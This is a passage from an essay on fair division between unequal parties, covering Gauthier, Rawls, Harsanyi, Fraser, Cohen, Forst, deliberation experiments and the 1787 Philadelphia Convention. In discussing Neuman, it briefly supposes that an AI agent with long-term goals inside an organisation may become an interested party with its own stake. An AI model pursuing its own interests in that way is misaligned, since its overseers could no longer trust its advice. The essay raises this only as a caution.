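| The same, after B makes up for the better field | 21 and 24 | 48.5 / 51.5 |

Torek concludes that the proviso gives people wide liberties to use things but few rights to keep others away from them. He thinks Gauthier's argument for Eve's claim to her plot is circular. Eve farms better because others leave her land alone, but whether they have to is the question Gauthier was trying to answer. If Torek is right, the proviso protects A's tools and effort but does little to support A's claim to the land.

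Lehning raises a related problem about things in fixed supply. Gauthier argues that being first to take an opportunity does not take advantage of others, just as the winner of a race does not take advantage of the other runners. Lehning replies that people competing for land are not like well-matched athletes. He also quotes Gauthier's concession that if all goods were in fixed supply, each person should take only an equal share. Since land is generally in fixed supply, Lehning thinks Gauthier should have accepted equal initial shares of natural resources, while letting people keep what their abilities earn.

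This matters for a deferred division because the undivided resource is often something nobody made. If the mineral field is fixed, Gauthier's concession suggests that A and B should start with half each. But if A's methods would yield so much more that B would be better off than under common use, Eve's argument could justify A in claiming most of the field.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whom Lehning follows here, questions the comparison with common use. Everyone might own the land jointly from the start, and then nobody could claim part of it without a collective decision. MacAskill's suggestion that claims beyond the solar system should require international agreement would put a similar rule into law.

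### Whether the proviso assumes the morality it should explain

Gauthier wants to derive morality from agreement, but the proviso is not part of what people agree to. Lehning compares the initial position to a knapsack that people bring to the bargaining table without having bargained over its contents. He argues that the proviso is a substantive moral principle because it decides which differences between people may affect their shares. The impartial procedure then mostly passes those differences on to the shares.

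Gauthier replies that rights have to come first, because people cannot bargain until it is clear who has what. He also argues that an impartial chooser, who wants to do as well as possible for herself but doesn't know which member of society she is, would pick the proviso. Since she might be anyone, she would reject rules that let some people gain at the expense of others.

Lehning thinks this argument begs the question, and he seems to be right. Gauthier sets up the choice so that the chooser can only choose mutual benefit, and he measures benefit against how each person would fare if the other were absent. If benefit were measured from equal shares of land, the same chooser would choose a different rule. Brian Barry, whom Lehning cites in a note, doubts that anyone could find out how people would fare without social cooperation.

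The argument from instability does not depend on this impartial chooser, because even a person with no moral views has a reason to avoid terms that will collapse. The parable therefore gives the proviso some support from self-interest, but only to the extent that people expect collapse. Where a dominant party can keep its weapons or automate its guards, Gauthier has to rely on the moral appeal of not taking advantage of people.

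Lehning would prefer two agreements, one on what rights people bring and another on how to share the surplus. But the parties would have to bargain over their rights before they had any, using whatever they happened to control. If A holds the seized land during those talks, it can demand a lot in return for giving it up.

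## Rawls's veil of ignorance

Luke plays classical piano, and Matthew plays jazz trumpet in the flat next door. Each can hear the other, and both want to play at the same hour every evening. The philosopher Braithwaite (1955) used game theory to work out how they should share the evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* credits him as the first professional philosopher to apply it formally to an ethical problem. In a 1957 textbook, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa put the neighbours' preferences into these numbers:

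| What happens in an evening | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 7 | 3 |
| Only Matthew plays | 4 | 10 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |
| Both play at once | 1 | 2 |

Luke prefers silence to both instruments playing at once, while Matthew prefers the noise. If they cannot agree, both will play, so noise is the disagreement point. Suppose they agree that Luke plays on a fraction $t$ of the evenings and Matthew on the rest. Luke's gain over the noise is then $3 + 3t$ and Matthew's is $8 - 7t$. The product of the two gains is largest when $t$ is 1/14, so Luke plays about once a fortnight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* give the same result for Nash's rule.

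Braithwaite's own method is more favorable to Luke. It uses a geometrical argument to put the two utility scales into a common unit, which here means multiplying Luke's utilities by 1.25. Noise, the fallback, then gives Luke 1.25 and Matthew 2, so Matthew is 0.75 ahead. As in the mineral field example, Braithwaite's recommended division preserves this lead, giving Luke 17 evenings out of every 43 and Matthew 26.

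Rawls objected in 1958 that Matthew gets nine more evenings than Luke only because he minds the noise less than silence. He imagined a more extreme case in which Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays, while Luke plays violin sonatas. By Braithwaite's reasoning it would be fair for Matthew to play as often as he liked, and Rawls thought something had clearly gone wrong. He accepted that game theory might explain how self-interested people behave, but denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" could be a principle of justice.

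The principle is harder to dismiss than the drummer example makes it seem. Employers and unions bargain over wages in much this way, and few people think every such settlement is unjust. If the purpose of moral rules is to benefit everyone who follows them, the rules also have to offer the stronger side enough for it to join. Rawls therefore needed another account of how people with conflicting interests could reach an agreement.

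### Choosing without knowing one's holdings

In Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people decide in advance how to regulate their claims against each other and what should be "the foundation charter of their society". They choose behind a veil of ignorance, in an imaginary setting he calls the original position. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* summarises it, they do not know their own or anyone else's social status, race, gender, assets, abilities or education. Nor do they know their religion or their idea of a good life. But they know general facts about economics and psychology, and they want more rather than less of what is useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities and income.

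The veil removes the three ways that holdings affect a deliberation. Suppose a delegate is negotiating over the mineral field but does not know whether she represents A, whose fallback is 40 units, or B, whose fallback is 10. She cannot threaten to walk away with 40 units, and she has no reason to design a rule that favours the party that has them. Having better advocates gives neither party an edge, because every delegate has the same information and reasons alike. Rawls concludes that there is no bargaining in the usual sense, and that one person's choice can stand for everyone's.

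Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. As quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, the first gives each person an equal right to a full set of basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". This last condition is the difference principle.

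The parties need to know something about their society to write tax laws, so Rawls lifts the veil in four stages. After choosing the principles, they hold a constitutional convention, where they learn their society's resources, level of development and political culture but still nothing about themselves. At the third stage they act as legislators, with full knowledge of general economic and social facts. Rawls removes the veil completely only at the last stage, when judges and officials apply the rules to particular cases. He expects the convention to secure the basic liberties and leaves the application of the difference principle mostly to the legislators.

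Rawls also defers distribution, but much less than MacAskill does. His legislators decide how to distribute income under a principle that the parties have already adopted, and they still do not know which share will be their own. By contrast, real delegates who put off dividing the field usually know more about their own strength when they return than when they left.

### How fair trades can add up to unfair conditions

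Once the veil has lifted, people know their holdings and start to trade, save and inherit. Rawls worried that unequal bargaining power would then return even if nobody cheated. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's requirement that a fair agreement eliminate "the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time" from social and historical tendencies.

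Suppose a household with 10 units makes 20 deals with much richer partners, all allowed by rules against fraud and coercion. Each deal is an even gamble in which the household gains or loses a fifth of what it has. If it wins ten and loses ten, it ends up with about 6.6 units, because a gain of a fifth followed by a loss of a fifth leaves it 4% poorer. The partners barely notice, because the stakes are a tiny part of their wealth. Across many such households, a few lucky ones gain enough to keep the average at 10 units, but most become poorer and have less to bargain with next time.

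Rawls therefore thinks the rules for individual deals can stay simple, and people may follow them without thinking about the overall effect. Other institutions have to keep correcting that effect to maintain what he calls background justice. *Distributive Justice and Taxation* treats taxes on wealth and inheritance as important tools for this, and interprets Rawls's later work as requiring limits on the wealth of the best off and some wealth for the worst off.

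The timing of distribution matters too. Rawls contrasts a welfare state, which gives income to the poor at the end of each period, with a "property-owning democracy", which spreads productive assets and education widely at the start. Alan Thomas, in a book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, argues that Rawls's principles are easiest to defend in a property-owning democracy. If distribution is deferred, a party that receives an income during the talks can live on it, but still falls behind if the other party owns the assets that grow fastest, as in the growth models described earlier.

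Readers of Rawls disagree about which institutions these requirements cover. Rawls applies his principles to the basic structure, meaning a society's main institutions. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that some readers include only institutions that can use legal coercion, which would leave out private corporations, while others include any institution with profound effects on people's lives. If A were a company that controlled most of a country's computing power, the principles would apply to it directly only under the second reading, although the state could still tax it under the first.

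### Keeping money out of politics

Background justice depends on legislators who will tax the rich, and the rich may be able to stop them. Rawls's answer is to guarantee the fair value of the political liberties. Even when everyone has the same legal right to vote, speak and stand for office, a billionaire can do much more with it than a cleaner. Rawls accepts that wealth makes most liberties more useful to some people than to others, but he makes an exception for the political liberties. People with similar talent and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and holding office, whatever their wealth.

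Rawls treats the political liberties differently because room for political influence is limited. One person's freedom of worship takes nothing from another's, but a party that buys most of the broadcasting time leaves less for its opponents. He proposed public funding of parties, limits on donations and fairer access to the media. He strongly criticised the United States Supreme Court for striking down limits on campaign spending in 1976.

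Fair value mainly corrects for differences in political voice. It would not stop an owner from threatening to close a factory or move abroad. Rawls set aside the possibility of leaving by assuming a closed society, which people enter only by birth and leave only by death. A real government has to consider whether heavy taxes on capital will drive it abroad, so citizens could be guaranteed equal influence on the law and still adopt one that concedes a great deal to those who can go elsewhere.

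For relations between countries, Rawls proposed a second original position. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), delegates do not know the size, population or relative strength of the country they represent. He expected them to agree on independence, non-aggression, keeping treaties, and helping societies too poor to sustain decent institutions, but not on a difference principle between countries. Charles Beitz had argued in 1979 that delegates who did not know what lay under their own territory would agree to share natural resources, since nobody deserves to be born above an oil field. Beitz seems to have the better argument about something like the mineral field. If a country's strength should not affect the rules because delegates do not know it, its geology should not affect them either.

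These remedies also need to be in force from the beginning. Rawls imagines a society that already has tax offices, courts and elections. If countries defer the question of distribution, there may be no international equivalents in the meantime. A framework that introduces background justice only after the founding deliberation would do nothing about the advantages that accumulate before it.

### Equal chances or the worst place

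The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device since the 1950s and reached a different conclusion. He assumed that someone choosing a society has an equal chance of becoming each of its members and wants the highest expected utility. If the population size is fixed, this person picks the society with the highest average utility. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that such a person would choose a utilitarian society, so uncertainty about one's identity does not by itself give priority to the worst off.

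Rawls thinks the parties would instead use the maximin rule and pick the society whose worst position is best. Suppose half the people in a society will be better off than the other half, and the parties can choose between three made-up schemes:

| Scheme | Income of the better-off half | Income of the worse-off half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Modest incentives | 70 | 55 | 62.5 |
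| Strong incentives | 120 | 30 | 75 |

Rawls's parties, following maximin, choose modest incentives because 55 is the highest income any scheme gives the worse-off half. If a unit of income is worth the same to everyone, Harsanyi's chooser selects strong incentives. But most people value an extra unit less as they get richer. If doubling someone's income always adds the same utility, Harsanyi's chooser also prefers modest incentives. On that assumption, if strong incentives gave the worse-off half 45 instead of 30, Harsanyi's chooser would accept that half's 10-unit loss relative to modest incentives for the sake of the other half's gain, but Rawls's parties would not.

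Harsanyi thought maximin was an absurd way to make decisions. He imagined someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash. Since death is the worst outcome, maximin requires the person to stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash.

Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule. He argued that it is reasonable when three conditions hold: people cannot estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the other options include outcomes they could not accept. He thought the original position came close to meeting these conditions. The veil conceals how many people hold each position, and a bad choice could mean slavery or persecution for the chooser and their descendants. Harsanyi replied that someone with no information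 about their position should treat each possibility as equally likely.

The second condition is the weakest part of Rawls's case. It is plausible that nobody would risk slavery for a higher income, which supports the basic liberties. It is much less plausible that someone guaranteed at least 55 would care little about a chance of 120. Rawls later relied less on maximin to defend the difference principle. Otsuka is surprised that philosophers have paid so little attention to Rawls's defence in *Justice as Fairness* (2001), which appeals to reciprocity, the idea that the better off should not gain at the expense of those who have less.

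Neither Harsanyi's chooser nor Rawls's would give A a larger share of the field just because A could seize it. Binmore (2007) compares the distribution of advantage behind the veil to a lottery, in which "devil take the hindmost" is unattractive because anyone might draw the last place. But B might get 30 units under one view and 55 under the other, a larger difference than most of the threats made in the earlier examples.

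### What an imaginary agreement can ask of the strong

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, objected in 1973 that a hypothetical agreement does not bind anyone. Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value. On Tuesday he discovers that it is a masterpiece. He does not have to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have done so on Monday. Likewise, A can admit that it would have accepted half the field before it knew its own strength and still refuse half now.

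Rawls came to describe the original position as a "device of representation". It brings together conditions that people already think fair, such as not letting wealth or race influence the choice of principles, and is used to work out what follows from them. It does not create an obligation. Dworkin thought the argument therefore rested on a deeper assumption, that people have a right to equal concern and respect. On this interpretation, the veil gives B a reason to put to A but no promise to hold A to. Countries that signed a treaty while really unsure who would become stronger would have made such a promise, so real ignorance, even partial, is a separate case.

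Buchanan wanted to know what unequal people would agree to when they know who they are, and he objected that the veil treats them as equals. Gauthier objected that Rawls's parties do not even know their own talents, so their agreement could not show real people, who know what they contribute, that the terms are rational for them.

Rawls does put equality into the premises, as he says himself. He defends this by arguing that nobody deserves the talents or the family they were born with, so these are arbitrary from a moral point of view. He then tests the whole theory by reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. This will not persuade someone who cares only about their own advantage. But Gauthier also needed a moral assumption when he excluded gains from coercion, and Buchanan, who excluded nothing,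 had to count a slave contract as an agreement. The choice seems to be between stating a moral premise openly and letting force decide.

Robert Nozick asked why the better placed should accept this. In the mineral field, an even split gives A only 10 units more than its fallback of 40, while B gains 40. A could fairly ask why terms that favour B so much are reasonable. Rawls answers that A's better fallback is itself good fortune, and that A still gains from cooperating. This answer is stronger if A inherited its 40 than if A built it up through effort, and it gives A no self-interested reason to accept an even split if A can get 65 by insisting.

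Rawls does consider whether people would keep the agreement. The parties behind the veil may agree only to principles they expect to be able to honour wherever they end up. He calls the difficulty of doing so the strains of commitment, and uses it as an argument against Harsanyi. Someone who gambled on strong incentives and landed in the worse-off half would have to live on 30 units so that others could have 120, and might well come to reject the arrangement. They would have less reason for regret if they had chosen modest incentives.

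The argument does more to protect B's interests than to secure A's compliance. A may also find it a strain to accept 50 units when it could have had 65. Rawls relies on people acquiring a sense of justice by growing up under just institutions, and the parties to a founding have not had that upbringing. He also assumes, following David Hume, that people's powers are similar enough that nobody can dominate the rest. A country or company with a decisive strategic advantage would break that assumption. The principles might still be right, but B would have no way to make A follow them. The veil is therefore most useful before such a lead exists, when A still needs B's agreement and B can ask for a division that A would have accepted without knowing which party it was.

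### Testing the veil on individuals

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested a simplified veil on 2,508 people in five online studies at DeepMind, an AI company. Each participant harvested trees in a group with an AI assistant and three other players. The other players were computer bots, but most participants did not know this. The four players had fields of very different quality. The participant chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible by helping the players with the best fields. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, and others chose behind the veil, without knowing.

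In the first four studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst off. In the two largest, the veil multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6 and 2.2. Multiplying even odds by 2.6, for example, raises the probability from 50% to about 72%. In the fifth study, the researchers labelled the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant effect. People may need words that describe a principle to think about its fairness.

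Weidinger and colleagues then assigned each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. This comes close to testing the strains of commitment. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the worst off, 66% of those who chose behind the veil kept their choice when it would now disadvantage them, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start. Most people who had chosen the largest total gave it up once it stopped helping them. Only 29% of those who had chosen it behind the veil kept it, as did 33% of the others.

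This supports Rawls's claim that people can stand by a choice they made behind the veil, though a third of them still switched. The second round was hypothetical, and the harvest bonus was at most £1.50. A government that could gain control of a large part of the world's resources would face a much stronger temptation to switch.

The studies also bear on the dispute with Harsanyi, since people might help the worst off only because they dislike risk. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether people mentioned fairness in explaining their choice accounted for 51%. The 51% may be too high, because people gave their reasons after choosing and may have looked for respectable ones. Participants also had only two principles to choose from, so they could not choose a compromise.

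Neuman raises the more general difficulty that people cannot forget who they are just because an experimenter asks them to. A rich person behind a veil still has a lifetime of experience as a rich person. He suggests that large language models, which have no inheritance or childhood, might come closer to Rawls's imagined chooser. He proposes testing models by telling them that they are rich, that they are poor, that they do not know their position, or that they have an equal chance of being anyone. The last two conditions would help separate Rawls's reasoning from Harsanyi's. Invented groups such as "Orins" and "Belans" would show whether a model responds to who is actually worst off or to familiar labels.

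Neuman does not claim that models are neutral. Their training data contains more text by educated and English-speaking writers, and their developers reward some ways of speaking about fairness. He also warns that an AI agent with long-term goals inside an organisation may become one more interested party. An adviser that A had built and instructed would be in that position. He thinks models can help people compare principles but cannot make a distribution legitimate by recommending it.

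### Testing it on groups

A founding is something people do together, and the best-known veil experiments used groups. In the 1980s the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer and their colleagues taught groups of five students four principles for distributing income. A group could maximise the lowest income, as Rawls recommends, or maximise the average, as Harsanyi's reasoning suggests. It could also maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, or while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Each group discussed the principles and had to choose one unanimously. The experimenters then assigned each member an income at random from a distribution that fitted the chosen principle, and paid them accordingly.

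The groups usually agreed. Over three quarters of them, in the United States, Canada and Poland, chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and almost none chose Rawls's principle. In the three schemes above, a guaranteed minimum of 40 would rule out strong incentives and lead to modest incentives, as maximin does, while a minimum of 25 would lead to strong incentives. So the groups agreed on the form of the rule, but how far they sided with Rawls depended on the level of the minimum, which they still had to negotiate.

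These results count against the claim that rational people behind a veil would choose the difference principle. They count much less against the veil itself. People who did not know their future incomes agreed on a rule that protected the poorest among them, which is what a founding framework would need from a veil. However, the participants were students dividing small sums, and none of them had military power or great wealth to disregard.

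Researchers later repeated the design with 470 people in groups of five at two American sites, and recorded who spoke. The discussions averaged about 19 minutes. Individual shares of the talking ranged from 1% to 58%, compared with an equal share of 20%. Women who were outnumbered spoke much less than men when the group decided by majority, but the gap disappeared when the decision had to be unanimous. Nobody in these groups knew what income they would receive, so ignorance of their future holdings did not give them an equal voice.

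## Fraser's test of equal participation

In the experiments on veiled groups, some people talked far more than others even though nobody knew what income they would receive. In a real founding, the parties would also know roughly what they hold. Deliberative democrats think rules are legitimate when the people living under them could agree to them through free public argument, so they have to explain how unequal people can argue fairly. The philosopher Nancy Fraser offers one explanation in her 1996 lectures, *Social Justice*, and in later work. She thinks people can use an imperfect deliberation to improve the conditions for the next one, so early inequality need not persist.

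### Parity of participation

Fraser argues that justice requires social arrangements that let all adults deal with one another as peers, which she calls parity of participation. In her view, this parity requires equal legal rights and at least two further conditions.

One of Fraser's conditions is that material resources be distributed so that everyone has independence and "voice". Someone who can vote but would lose her home if she spoke against her landlord lacks independence, and someone who works two jobs and can never get to a meeting lacks voice. The condition rules out deprivation, exploitation and gross disparities in wealth, income and leisure time.

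The other condition is that institutions treat everyone with equal respect. Fraser needs both conditions because one can fail while the other is met. Her examples are a Black Wall Street banker who cannot get a taxi to pick him up, and a skilled white worker who loses his job when a speculative merger closes his factory.

In a footnote, she also allows for a political obstacle. Under winner-take-all voting, a near-permanent minority may never have a say, even if its members are neither poor nor despised. Her later work makes political representation a full part of the theory, including the question of who gets to take part. MacAskill's American-led convention would do badly on this part of the test even if the other countries were rich, because they would attend mainly to give input.

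Fraser accepts that parity allows some economic inequality, but holds that beyond some threshold it stops people from taking part as peers. She leaves the threshold for further investigation, so we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether A, with a fallback of 40 units, and B, with 10, meet the condition. If B's 10 units come from its own farms and pay for a competent delegation, B may be able to argue as A's peer. If B earns them in A's mines, A can cut them off, and B is not independent.

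### Why Fraser thinks the circle is not vicious

People will disagree about what parity requires in a particular case. Fraser wants citizens, rather than philosophers, to settle these disagreements through fair democratic deliberation, because she thinks people are bound only by rules they can regard themselves as having written. But the deliberation is fair only if citizens already have parity. She admits in the lectures that this is an "unavoidable circularity", and she kept the argument in *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003), her exchange with the philosopher Axel Honneth.

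She says the circle is not vicious because people can take part in a practice at two levels, by engaging in it or by joining in criticism of it. Women who could not vote had nothing like parity in elections, but they wrote, marched and argued for the vote and eventually won it. A society can therefore start to correct its exclusions before everyone is equal.

In later work Fraser describes deliberation as "good enough" if its outcomes reduce disparities, so that the next round takes place on somewhat fairer terms. Suppose, for illustration, that A's share exceeds B's by 30 units, as in the 65 to 35 division. If each round of talks cuts the gap by a fifth, it is about 10 units after five rounds. If each round widens it by a tenth instead, it is about 48. In both cases the outcome of one round affects the terms of the next, but only the second is a vicious circle. If A's faster growth also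 widens the gap by a quarter between rounds, talks that cut it by a fifth only keep it at 30.

So Fraser seems right that the circle involves no contradiction. Whether a particular deliberation is good enough is an empirical question, and *On the Circularity of Democratic Justice* argues that she gives little reason to expect that one will be. Privileged people would have to want to change rules that benefit them, know about the people those rules silence, and have the means to act. The article quotes the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who observed that economic and political inequality tend to reinforce each other in actual democracies.

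Fraser also relies on groups that marginalised people create for themselves. Feminists used these groups to develop and spread terms like "date rape" and "sexual harassment", which named wrongs that mainstream debate had overlooked. *On the Circularity of Democratic Justice* replies that excluded people cannot join the decisions that exclude them. The feminist example counts against this as a general claim, since sexual harassment did become a matter of law. But the campaigners had courts and legislatures to appeal to. Fraser accepts that international campaigns cannot succeed without formal institutions that turn public opinion into binding decisions, and a founding between states would begin without these institutions.

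Sometimes the parties also disagree about the ground rules of the argument. Elliott's *Participatory Parity and Indigenous Decolonization Struggles* applies Fraser's approach to countries founded by settlers, where decolonisation requires people to question the assumptions behind public debate. In the mineral field case, if the parties agree to discuss only claims that A's courts recognise, B may be unable to present much of its case.

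A founding raises a further difficulty because Fraser's argument depends on a later round of deliberation. If the parties divide the field permanently at their first convention, they cannot use what they learn to correct the division. This is a reason to postpone permanent decisions and hold a series of conventions, as MacAskill suggests, but only if each convention narrows the gap by more than it widens before the next one.

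The remedy in *On the Circularity of Democratic Justice* is to make the conditions for fair deliberation harder to change than other rules, for example by requiring a supermajority. It suggests protecting only a minimum, such as a minimum wage, an elected government with universal suffrage, and freedom from contempt that seriously damages people's lives. A higher standard would take too many choices away from citizens. For example, they might want Rawls's difference principle, but full parity might forbid the inequalities that principle allows.

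A supermajority rule would help B keep a fair position once it had one. But if B lacks the minimum when the rule takes effect, A needs only a blocking minority to keep B below it.

### What Cohen and Forst would require first

Joshua Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, sets a stricter standard for the discussion itself. As *Democratic legitimacy and deliberative theory* quotes him, outcomes are legitimate only if they "could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals". Cohen's participants are equal in that the existing distribution of power and resources neither affects their chances to contribute nor carries any authority in the discussion. A therefore could not argue for keeping the field simply because A already occupies it.

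Cohen's condition concerns what wealth can do and leaves open how much anyone may have. The parties could try to meet it by paying for every delegation from a common fund and drawing lots for control of the agenda. In practice it may require much more. The philosopher Fabienne Peter mentions access to education, access to the media and rules on how far income and wealth can influence politics. Cohen is also describing an ideal for real institutions to imitate. According to Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen argues in a later essay that deliberation should build on a radical change in power relations and cannot replace it.

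The German philosopher Rainer Forst says more about what must come first. He starts from a right to justification, meaning that people can demand reasons for the rules they live under. The reasons must be reciprocal, so nobody may claim what they deny to others, and general, so they are acceptable to everyone affected. Fundamental justice exists when everyone has enough standing and power to demand such reasons and to contest rules that nobody can justify to them. Maximal justice is the fully justified society that people with this power would then work out. *Paridade participativa e direito à justificação* (2017), a comparison of the two theories, concludes that Forst's principle plays a similar role to Fraser's parity.

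Forst's distinction comes closest to a principled defence of deferral. The parties can leave most of the distribution until later, as long as they settle the power to demand reasons now. But this only reduces the circularity, since A still has to agree to give B that power while A is the stronger party.

Applied to the mineral field, the three views would require different things:

| View | What B needs before the talks | What the talks can settle |
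|---|---|---|
| Fraser | Secure resources for an independent life and its own delegation, equal respect, and a say in decisions | What further equality parity requires, and the division of the field |
| Cohen | The same chance as A to set the agenda, make proposals and object, whatever each side owns | The division, without treating present possession as a reason |
| Forst | The power to demand reasons from A and to contest rules that A cannot justify | Everything else, including how far to equalise holdings |

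### Do advantaged people dominate organised discussions?

Fraser doubts that people can set aside their inequalities by agreeing to talk as if they were equals. Research on juries, much of it with mock juries, supports her. Alice Siu (2017) reports in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* that most of these studies found that men spoke significantly more than women, and that jurors with higher incomes and higher-status jobs spoke more than others. The foreperson was almost always a man.

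Deliberative Polls have produced different results. The political scientist James Fishkin devised these events, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small moderated groups and questions experts from both sides. Participants answer the same anonymous questionnaire before and after.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions*, analysed 21 such polls, mostly in the United States and Britain, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. They placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and checked whether a group's average moved towards the view its advantaged members initially held. The advantaged categories were men, people with above-median education, people with above-median income, and people with all three advantages.

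By each of these measures, groups moved towards the advantaged members' view slightly less than half the time (44.7% to 48.5%). The average movement never exceeded 0.015 in either direction. People did respond to the discussion, since a typical participant's opinion moved by about 0.2. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and on each single measure the advantaged moved slightly further.

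Siu examined five American polls, four of them online, with 1,474 participants in 99 groups. She found no significant difference between men and women in speaking time, words or number of statements. In the poll on health care and education, nonwhite participants spoke for about 20 minutes each and white participants for 13. Groups moved towards the opinions of their male members 51.5% of the time and towards those of their more educated members 54.2% of the time, though in one poll they moved towards the more educated members 71.4% of the time. People who talked more had no more influence than others. Some of these tests used only one or two polls, partly because the other transcripts did not identify the speakers.

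Neither study is an independent check on the method, since Siu works at the Stanford centre associated with Deliberative Polling and Fishkin is one of Luskin's co-authors. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that inequality always distorts discussion. Siu credits the balanced materials, the experts and especially the moderators, whom the organisers train to draw everyone out.

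How a group decides also affects who speaks. In the 470-person study described earlier, by Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker, a unanimity rule closed the gap in speaking time between men and outnumbered women. Under majority rule, the gap also disappeared when there were many women. People seem to speak up, or others seem to listen, when the group cannot decide without them. If so, voice depends partly on the power to block a decision, which supports Forst's view that this kind of power has to come first. But a simple unanimity rule is a crude way to provide that power because it helps whoever is outnumbered, which in talks between one rich country and many poor ones would be the rich country.

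Siu also found that groups with more highly educated members gave fewer reasons for their opinions, as did groups with more white members. She suggests that people whose position already gives their words weight may feel less need to justify themselves. If that holds in a founding, B would do most of the explaining, while A could state what it wanted without giving reasons. Forst's right to demand reasons is meant to prevent this.

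Deliberative Polls also give every participant the same briefing and experts, which founding delegations would not share. This matters because *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. In a founding, A could hire better researchers, so even delegates who followed the best argument they heard might hear more good arguments for A's side.

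### What equal speaking time leaves in place

Participants in these forums answered questions about public policy. They could not take each other's property and did not have to give up their own. The polls show that well-organised discussion can make voices more equal and that advantaged people sometimes change their minds. But participants gave up nothing by changing an answer on a questionnaire, whereas A would be giving up part of the field. A could listen respectfully to every speech and still refuse to sign. Crooked Timber also doubts that agreement in a deliberative forum has much political effect by itself.

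Voice is also only one of the three channels through which holdings affect a deliberation, and it may account for little of their effect. In the earlier mineral field example, A gained 5 units from having better advocates and 15 from having a better fallback. Equal speaking time and equally good advisers would remove the 5 units, but no rule about who speaks can change the fallbacks.

Fraser's material condition does more than equal time because independence improves B's fallback. Suppose the framework gives B an income that raises its fallback from 10 to 25, while A's stays at 40. The Nash formula then gives A 57.5 and B 42.5. But suppose A can credibly threaten to destroy everything B has, at a cost of 5 units to itself. The disagreement point becomes 35 and 0, and the division is 67.5 to 32.5, the same as under A's threat when B had only 10 units to lose. The extra income helps B only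 if A cannot destroy it, so the framework would also have to limit what A can do to B during the talks.

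## The Philadelphia Convention of 1787

The convention that wrote the United States Constitution met in Philadelphia from May 25 to September 17, 1787. MacAskill admires it for agreeing on a method and leaving much else open. But its delegates also had to decide how many votes each state would have in the new Congress, and they put off one of their most bitter disputes, over the slave trade, for twenty years. Holdings, votes and delay affected each other over the next several decades.

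Fifty-five delegates from twelve states attended, and 39 signed the Constitution, according to Teaching American History, a site that publishes documents of the period. Rhode Island sent no delegates. The states already had a common government under the Articles of Confederation, with a weak Congress in which each state had one vote, whatever its size.

### Choosing how to vote

The rule of one vote per state came from the Continental Congress of the 1770s. The political theorist Jon Elster describes that choice in a course on the Convention, summarised in *Rationalité et sciences sociales*. The Congress could have given one vote to each delegate, one to each state, or weighted the states' votes by population and wealth, but it needed a voting rule to choose among these options. With one vote per state, the small states would impose that rule, and with weighted votes, the large states would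 impose weighting. Elster calls the choice fundamentally indeterminate. The rule the Congress adopted became a decisive precedent.

The rule of one vote per state carried over to the Philadelphia Convention. Pennsylvania's delegates wanted to refuse the small states an equal vote there, but never formally proposed it. When the Convention later set up a committee to find a compromise on the upper house, James Wilson of Pennsylvania objected, without success, that the committee would decide by the very rule in dispute.

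The rule helped only the states whose delegates were present. Ballingrud and Dougherty (2018), in *Coalitional Instability and the Three‐Fifths Compromise*, call a rule for sharing out seats stable if no majority of the voting states prefers another rule on offer. They assume that each state prefers whichever rule gives it the largest share. They find that equal shares were stable with all thirteen states present, but that the result depended on which states were deciding. New Hampshire's delegates did not arrive until late July, after the main vote on representation, because their state had not found the money to send them. A lack of money can therefore keep a party from taking part in a decision.

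### What the small states could threaten

Virginia, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had nearly half of the American population, and their leading delegates wanted representation in both houses of Congress to be based on population. Delaware's delegates had instructions to insist on an equal vote for each state. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, notes that they had asked their legislature for these instructions. The instructions helped answer the doubt that bargainers can bind themselves, because a delegate who gave in would have to disobey his own state. According to Murray Rothbard's *Conceived in Liberty, Volume 5* (Mises Institute), George Read threatened to lead Delaware out of the Convention.

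On June 30 another Delaware delegate, Gunning Bedford, told the large states, "I do not, gentlemen, trust you," as Concordia University Irvine quotes him. He said that if they dissolved the confederation, the small states would find a more honourable foreign ally. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania replied on July 5, "This Country must be united. If persuasion does not unite it, the sword will." He added that the stronger side would hang the weaker as traitors.

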